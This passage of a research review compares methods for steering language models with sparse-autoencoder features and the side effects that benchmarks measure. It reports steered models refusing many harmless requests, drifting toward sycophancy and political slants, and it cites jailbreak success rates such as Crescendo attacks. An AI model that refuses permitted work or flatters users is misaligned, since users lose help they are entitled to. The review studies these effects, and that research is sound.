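To recover useful features that feature splitting has pushed down the ranking, NIFS starts at the top, and for each "core" feature it adds the few features with the most similar decoder vectors, until the list is full. A neighbour i gets a smaller weight than a core feature:

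weight of i = (its average activation) × (its highest cosine similarity to any core feature)

Neighbours beat the same number of random features from the same pool by 2 to 6 points under the four rankings, so similarity carries information. In Gemma 3 12B, a larger and newer model, NIFS helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, mostly by less than 2 points.

The features look less convincing. For reducing toxic text in Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked core feature is about differing perspectives in relationships, and its nearest neighbours are about women's health at work (similarity 0.54) and programming errors (0.44). The fourth is about strong frustration or anger, and its nearest neighbour, profanity, has a similarity of only 0.20. Because the weight grows with similarity, the programming errors feature gets about twice the multiplier of the profanity feature. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that NIFS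 does little good when the core feature is irrelevant. In these examples, if the labels are right, it may also do some harm by adding more irrelevant features at higher weights.

### A budget for firing rates

Morise's method, DESSIRT, chooses features as a set, so that each new one takes account of those already in the vector. It describes a collection of texts by how often each feature fires on it. If feature i fires at rate p in one collection and q in another, the distance between them on that feature is

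j_i = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures how much knowing whether the feature fires on a text helps identify which collection the text came from. In bits, it is 0 for a feature that fires equally often in both collections and about 0.15 for one that fires 10% of the time in the first and 50% in the second.

The goal is a vector that brings the model's firing rates close to those of the target texts, so DESSIRT has to predict how a vector changes them. Starting from a rate p_i, it takes the change to be roughly proportional to

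p_i(1 − p_i)(w_i · v)

where w_i is the feature's encoder direction. The total distance to the target then becomes a quadratic function of how much of each decoder vector goes into v. The algorithm adds one feature at a time, always the one that would reduce that distance most, and recalculates the amounts.

At this step, DESSIRT computes the same kind of distance to a reference collection, ideally ordinary text, and excludes any candidate feature that would push that distance past a set limit, the budget. Unlike the other methods, this in principle limits how much steering disturbs everything else.

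The limit is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. It applies to each feature as it joins the vector, so the finished vector has no limit, and the engineer then multiplies that vector by whatever steering scale works. In the experiments, the reference was the pooled set of example questions, which included no general text. The formula also underestimates changes in rare features. A feature that almost never fires has p_i near 0, so its predicted change is near 0 whatever the vector is. At a firing rate of 0.1%, the factor p_i(1 − p_i) is 250 times smaller than at 50%. Suddenly switching on a rare, irrelevant feature is a typical side effect of steering, but it would barely count toward the budget.

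In Morise's test with seven kinds of question, the steered model got no hint of which kind to ask, so the vector had to supply it. Another model classified the questions. SDCV and a prompt naming the kind of question served as comparisons. These are the shares of 200 questions of the right kind in instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, each at the best setting that kept the question well formed:

| Kind of question | DESSIRT, layer 20 | DESSIRT, layer 31 | SDCV, layer 20 | SDCV, layer 31 | Prompt |
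|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 0.790 | 0.800 | 0.755 | 0.780 | 0.975 |
| Causes | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Scope | 0.640 | 0.925 | 0.755 | 0.595 | 0.255 |
| Consequences | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.930 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| Implementation | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.750 |
| Evidence | 0.760 | 0.995 | 0.855 | 0.995 | 0.910 |
| Alternatives | 0.965 | 0.940 | 0.795 | 0.955 | 0.910 |

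At layer 20, DESSIRT and SDCV are nearly level, with averages of 0.865 and 0.858. At layer 31, DESSIRT leads by 0.946 to 0.884, and three-quarters of that lead comes from questions about scope. DESSIRT could also use whichever of two budgets worked better for each kind of question, which gave it more chances to do well. In Llama 3.1 8B, it beat SDCV on every kind except scope, where SDCV was well ahead (0.725 against 0.495). So DESSIRT's more careful design has a modest advantage over SDCV, which amplifies the features that differ most. A larger budget didn't reliably strengthen the steering or worsen the text, which suggests that the budget doesn't control what it was meant to.

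### What happens after the vector is built

The methods put most of their effort into filtering features before steering. They check much less of what the finished vector does.

| Method | What it does about unwanted features | What the evaluation checks besides the target |
|---|---|---|
| SDCV | Makes them a smaller share of the vector | Relevance of the successful answers |
| STA | Drops those below two thresholds | Knowledge, maths, fluency |
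| SAE-SSV | Leaves them out of training | Variety of words, disordered text |
| CorrSteer | Adds at most one feature per layer | Answers that became wrong, refusals of harmless requests |
| NIFS | Replaces some with neighbours of better-ranked features | Fluency |
| DESSIRT | Rejects those over the budget | Fluency and format, firing rates in later layers |

SDCV and NIFS are close to pure filters. Their evaluations could not detect a loss of ability or a change in behaviour on unrelated requests. The evaluations of STA and CorrSteer could, and they showed that one method lowered maths scores and the other made the model refuse harmless requests. This is some reason to expect similar damage from methods not tested this way.

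Only Morise looked at what a finished vector does to features. Llama 3.1 8B reads a prepared text, and a steering vector for questions about implementation is added at layer 16 for a single token. SAEs at five layers from 16 to 31 then record the firing rates. As the steering scale increases, the distance to the target texts falls and then rises, reaching its minimum at a similar scale in every layer. The vector's effect therefore keeps its intended direction through the later layers. By the next token, its effect on the model's state is small, so a vector has to act on every token to keep working.

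However, the distance is a sum over all features, so it doesn't show which ones changed. A vector could get closer to the target on some features while raising a few unrelated ones. The same recordings could be used to calculate each feature's contribution separately, which would show whether this happened.

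## What do broader tests find about the side effects of steering?

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers who built a steering method also chose what to measure. Three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 apply the same tests to many methods, and two other studies examine how steering with SAE features harms a model trained to follow instructions. None of them includes SAE-TS or FGAA. Their results show which side effects a corrected vector would have to avoid, but not whether it avoids them.

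### Steering against prompting

SteerScope, by Yang and colleagues, is the widest of the three benchmarks. It tests 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at up to 14 strengths each. Methods that work at a single layer intervene at layer 20. The targets are 500 concepts from AxBench's list, and GPT-4o-mini scores each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly the target concept appears.

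Eleven of SteerScope's 15 metrics measure side effects. Two are judge ratings, for fluency and for whether the answer addresses the user's instruction. Four are scores on tests of knowledge (MMLU), language understanding, mathematics and following precise instructions. The other five cover social bias (two metrics), truthfulness, successful jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests. For metric j the researchers compute

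d_j = (score without steering − score with steering) / (range of the metric)

with the sign reversed where a lower score is better, and average the eleven results. A composite of 0.10 means that the model got worse by a tenth of each metric's range on average. Such an average can hide a serious loss. A method that cut maths accuracy from 100% to zero and changed nothing else would score 0.09.

As a baseline, a language model writes a short instruction to include the concept, and the tested model reads it before the question. Activation steering could express the concepts more strongly than this prompt, but on both Gemma models, every method that did so had a larger composite side effect, meaning the model got worse at other things. A-PSR, one of the best methods, learns a steering direction for every layer and a gate that sets the strength at each token. On the 9B model, it raised the concept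 rating by 1.30 points, with a composite side effect of 0.12.

This result doesn't depend much on giving the eleven metrics equal weight. Yang and colleagues drew random weights a million times, and when every combination was equally likely, the prompt was unbeaten in more than 99.8% of draws. When they concentrated the weight on a few metrics, the figure fell to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might find a steering method that suits them better than the prompt.

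Two of the 23 methods use an SAE, and both add the decoder vector of a single feature. The first uses the feature whose description is the concept. The second, SAE-A, uses the feature that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it. Yang and colleagues plot the composite scores of these methods but don't tabulate them. They do tabulate the changes in the three judge ratings. The table here gives those changes for 50 concepts with English prompts, at the strength that worked best for each method overall. It also includes difference-in-means, the looser version of CAA that served as a baseline for SAE-TS.

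| Method | 2B: concept gained | 2B: instruction lost | 2B: fluency lost | 9B: concept gained | 9B: instruction lost | 9B: fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| SAE, described feature | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
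| SAE-A | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The SAE methods added little of the target concepts to the answers and still made them worse. On the 9B model, the described feature raised the concept rating by 0.20 and lowered the instruction rating by 0.30. In a separate run, it raised AxBench's combined score by 0.03 on the 2B model and 0.07 on the 9B model, while prompting raised it by 0.79 and 1.06.

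The test puts SAE features at a disadvantage by using the same strength for every concept. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a uniform strength turned the output to gibberish for some features and was too weak for others. Yang and colleagues also didn't filter features by output score. With that filter, the SAE steering scores in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* were nearly three times AxBench's, though part of that gain came from other changes to the test. Better features and individual strengths would probably narrow the gap, but it is very large.

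SteerScope includes neither corrected vector, even in its wider catalogue of more than 30 methods. The only two SAE methods in that catalogue are the ones in the table. The other two benchmarks, SteeringSafety and FaithSteer-BENCH, test no SAE methods.

Side effects also depended on the language of the prompts. When Yang and colleagues used instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the described feature raised the concept rating about as much as in English. But the loss in instruction rating grew from 0.15 to 0.31 on the 2B model and from 0.30 to 0.44 on the 9B model. The topic tests of SAE-TS and FGAA could not reveal such a change because they used one or two short English openings.

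At low strengths, some methods improved the model's MMLU score. Soo and colleagues had seen a similar rise on MMLU-Pro and compared it to the benefit of a little noise. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering directions in the 2B model, some of the gains disappeared or turned into losses. Those gains therefore came from the particular directions, not from small disturbances in general.

### The cost of one refusal feature

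In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They recorded which features of a layer-6 SAE were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped candidates from this set to 12 on 250 prompts and chose feature 22373, which increased refusals most strongly and consistently.

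The table compares two clamp values with a system prompt that tells the model to consider safety before answering. WildGuard contains harmful and harmless requests, many of them disguised. Crescendo is a jailbreak that works up to a harmful request over several turns.

| Measure | Unsteered | System prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
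| Crescendo attacks that succeed | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Refuses harmless requests (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Refuses harmless requests (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The lower clamp value raised refusals of harmful WildGuard requests by 32 points and refusals of harmless ones by 35. The system prompt stopped more of the Crescendo attacks than either clamp did and left the exam scores almost unchanged, but it made the model refuse more than half of XSTest's harmless questions.

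O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the exam answers, so the scores dropped because the model gave more wrong answers. On MMLU it picked option C much more than any other letter, and scores fell in every subject category, including those unrelated to safety.

They then checked whether a refusal feature is a special case. Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy could reduce accuracy even more, and one of the model's errors was that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals of harmful WildGuard requests from 60% to 80% and cut the MMLU score from 68% to 59%. (The Llama table gives 60.65% both for refusals of harmless XSTest questions and for GSM8K accuracy, so one of those two figures may be a copying error.)

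O'Brien and colleagues don't know why steering one feature has such wide effects. They suggest steering only when a classifier flags a prompt as risky, which would leave harmless requests unaffected. A better steering vector might also help, but they tested only different clamp values, not different vectors.

### The cost of choosing features automatically

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Auto Steer chooses features much as FGAA does. Given a description such as "be funny", it generates example texts that do and don't show the behaviour, finds the SAE features that distinguish them, and optimises an activation value for each feature. It has no equivalent of the effect approximator.

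The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B three questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects while steering them towards each of 14 behaviours in turn. The models had to reason in writing before answering, and GPT-4o-mini rated that reasoning out of 5 for the behaviour and for coherence.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
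| | Coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| | Correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| | Coherence | 4.95 | 4.94 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| | Correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer produced more of the target behaviour than prompting did, but lowered accuracy by 20 points on the smaller model and 13.5 on the larger one. The behaviour averages understate Auto Steer's effect, because exam answers are already professional and analytical without steering, though they contained no humour. The 8B model answered 32% of questions correctly when steered towards humour and 25% when steered to be "educational", which is the rate expected from guessing among four options. The researchers counted answers without the required tag as wrong, so some of this loss comes from text too broken to contain an answer.

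Prompting looks better than it should for the 70B model because the prompt raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, and a prompt that changes almost nothing will not harm accuracy. The study also used a single setting per behaviour, so it can't show whether weaker steering would have matched the prompt's behaviour score with less loss of accuracy. Sprejer and colleagues expect similar feature-based methods to have the same problem. This is plausible for the way FGAA chooses features, but it hasn't been tested for vectors that the approximator has corrected.

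Their data are relevant to the SAE-TS evaluation, in which Chalnev and colleagues used coherence to check the model's general capabilities. Across individual answers, coherence and correctness correlated at only about 0.30 in both models. Answers with a coherence rating close to 1 were correct 30 to 35% of the time, compared with 70 to 90% for answers rated 5. But a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether an answer was right, so a steered model could keep its coherence score and still lose a good deal of its knowledge.

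### Effects on other safety behaviours and under altered prompts

Exam scores can also stay steady while other behaviour changes. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, used CAA and four other methods on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered the models to stop refusing, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, then measured everything else on 18 datasets. Their measure of side effects is

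entanglement = √(mean of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

taken over all the datasets outside the target. Squaring the changes stops an improvement on one dataset from cancelling a loss on another, as it can in SteerScope's composite.

Entanglement was below 2% for reasoning scores, whatever the researchers steered. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as sycophancy or prolonging a conversation unnecessarily, and in moral and political judgements. These changes exceeded 10% in Llama and were about 5% in the other two models. Steering against one kind of hallucination also made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama with right-leaning ones. A vector that is safe in one model could therefore have side effects in another.

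By default, Siu and colleagues discard any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. This filter resembles the loss rule in SAE-TS, which limits how much each training vector may damage the model's predictions. Without the filter, steering was more effective against refusals and hallucinations, but entanglement often more than doubled. So a general limit on disturbance helps, but it didn't prevent the social and political shifts, which supports the earlier worry that loss is only a rough measure of side effects.

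Steering can also fail when the user words a request differently. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four methods on six models, using one fixed strength per method, chosen on separate data. To pass their three gates, a method must control the behaviour, preserve the model's abilities and keep working when the prompt changes. For refusal, they report gate results on four of the models for CAA and ITI, which both add a fixed direction. Neither method passed the control gate on any of the four models. CAA preserved abilities on all four and ITI on none, and only CAA on Gemma 7B passed the gate for prompt changes.

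The most damaging change to the prompt was encoding it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. For CAA against hallucination in Llama 2 7B Chat, the average probability of the wanted answer fell from 0.78 to 0.49. But nearly all the Base64 results are close to 0.5, which is what a model would get by guessing between two options if it couldn't read the question. Ding and colleagues list only steered models in that comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the steering failed or the models couldn't decode the prompt.

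### Recovery in the middle of an answer

SAE-TS and FGAA have results only for base models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A larger model trained as an assistant may respond differently to the same steering. McKenzie and colleagues asked five instruction-tuned models to explain things like how to calculate a probability, while steering them with an SAE feature unrelated to the question. They set the steering strength separately for each feature so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100.

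When steered, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped, wrote a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and started again. One answer about probability began with standing, sitting and lying positions. The model then announced a mistake and gave a much better explanation, though it still included a law of optics. It restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved the answer in 3.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers included a restart.

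The researchers ran two further experiments to find the cause. In the first, they gave the unsteered 70B model the off-topic opening of a steered answer and let it continue. It restarted more often than the steered model (7 to 13.5% of the time against 2 to 3%) and improved the answer in about 95% of those cases, compared with about 50% under steering. Off-topic text in the answer is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the steering vector makes recovery harder.

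In the second experiment, the researchers compared what the model wrote after restarting with what it wrote after an on-topic passage of the same length, with the vector active in both cases. Text after a restart scored 54.5, text after the passage scored 30.4, and steered text with no passage before it scored 8.7. On-topic context therefore explains about half of the improvement, and the researchers could not identify the source of the rest.

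The original evaluations could not have shown this behavior, because a base model that continues "I think" has no question to return to, and a 32-token rollout leaves little room for a restart. An effect approximator fitted to such rollouts would not account for recovery, so it could overestimate how long a large assistant model stays on the target topic. The error would be small at a restart rate of 3.8%. But telling the 70B model to get back on track whenever it noticed itself going off topic raised the rate to 31.7%, and a developer might well put such an instruction in a system prompt.

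The comparison doesn't show which property of the model matters, because the 70B model differs from the others in size and training, and also from the Gemma models in architecture. McKenzie and colleagues also counted only restarts that the model announced, so the smaller models may recover in ways that their judge didn't count.

### Which side effects could an SAE-based correction detect?

SAE-TS and FGAA base their corrections on feature effects, so a side effect can influence them only if the prompts elicit it, the SAE has a feature for it, and averaging doesn't cancel it out.

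Refusals of harmless requests could meet all three conditions. O'Brien and colleagues found five features in Phi-3 Mini that increase refusals, so an SAE can represent the behaviour, and refusing 41% of harmless requests would noticeably shift the averages. The rollouts would have to contain requests and come from a model that has learned to refuse. Chalnev and colleagues' rollouts meet neither requirement, so correcting for these refusals would require fitting a new approximator.

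Detecting the refusals would not let SAE-TS remove them, because it subtracts the same term for every target. An engineer could instead give the refusal features negative weights in an FGAA target. Negative features did badly in FGAA's own tests, perhaps because most of them were already inactive. Here they would only have to cancel the increase in refusal features that the steering vector causes, which is closer to what the linear approximator can predict.

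Political shifts are harder to detect because they can cancel out. If steering makes a model agree more with right-leaning statements and less with left-leaning ones, the average activation of an agreement feature might not change over rollouts that include both kinds of statement. To detect the shift, an engineer would have to suspect it in advance and average each kind separately.

Of the side effects, loss of ability changes the text and the features it activates the least. If steering makes the model choose C when the answer is B, the text differs by only one letter. A wrong sum in a maths solution activates the same features for numbers and arithmetic as a right one. Duan's single-step measurement might detect a disturbance, but it wouldn't show whether the answer would be wrong.

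Steering may also cause damage that an SAE's features don't capture. Duan cites research in which much of an SAE's reconstruction error was predictable from the model's state, so the part that no feature describes has some structure. If the model uses that part to answer questions, a steering vector could disturb it without changing any feature. Testing the steered model on questions with known answers would still reveal the loss of accuracy.
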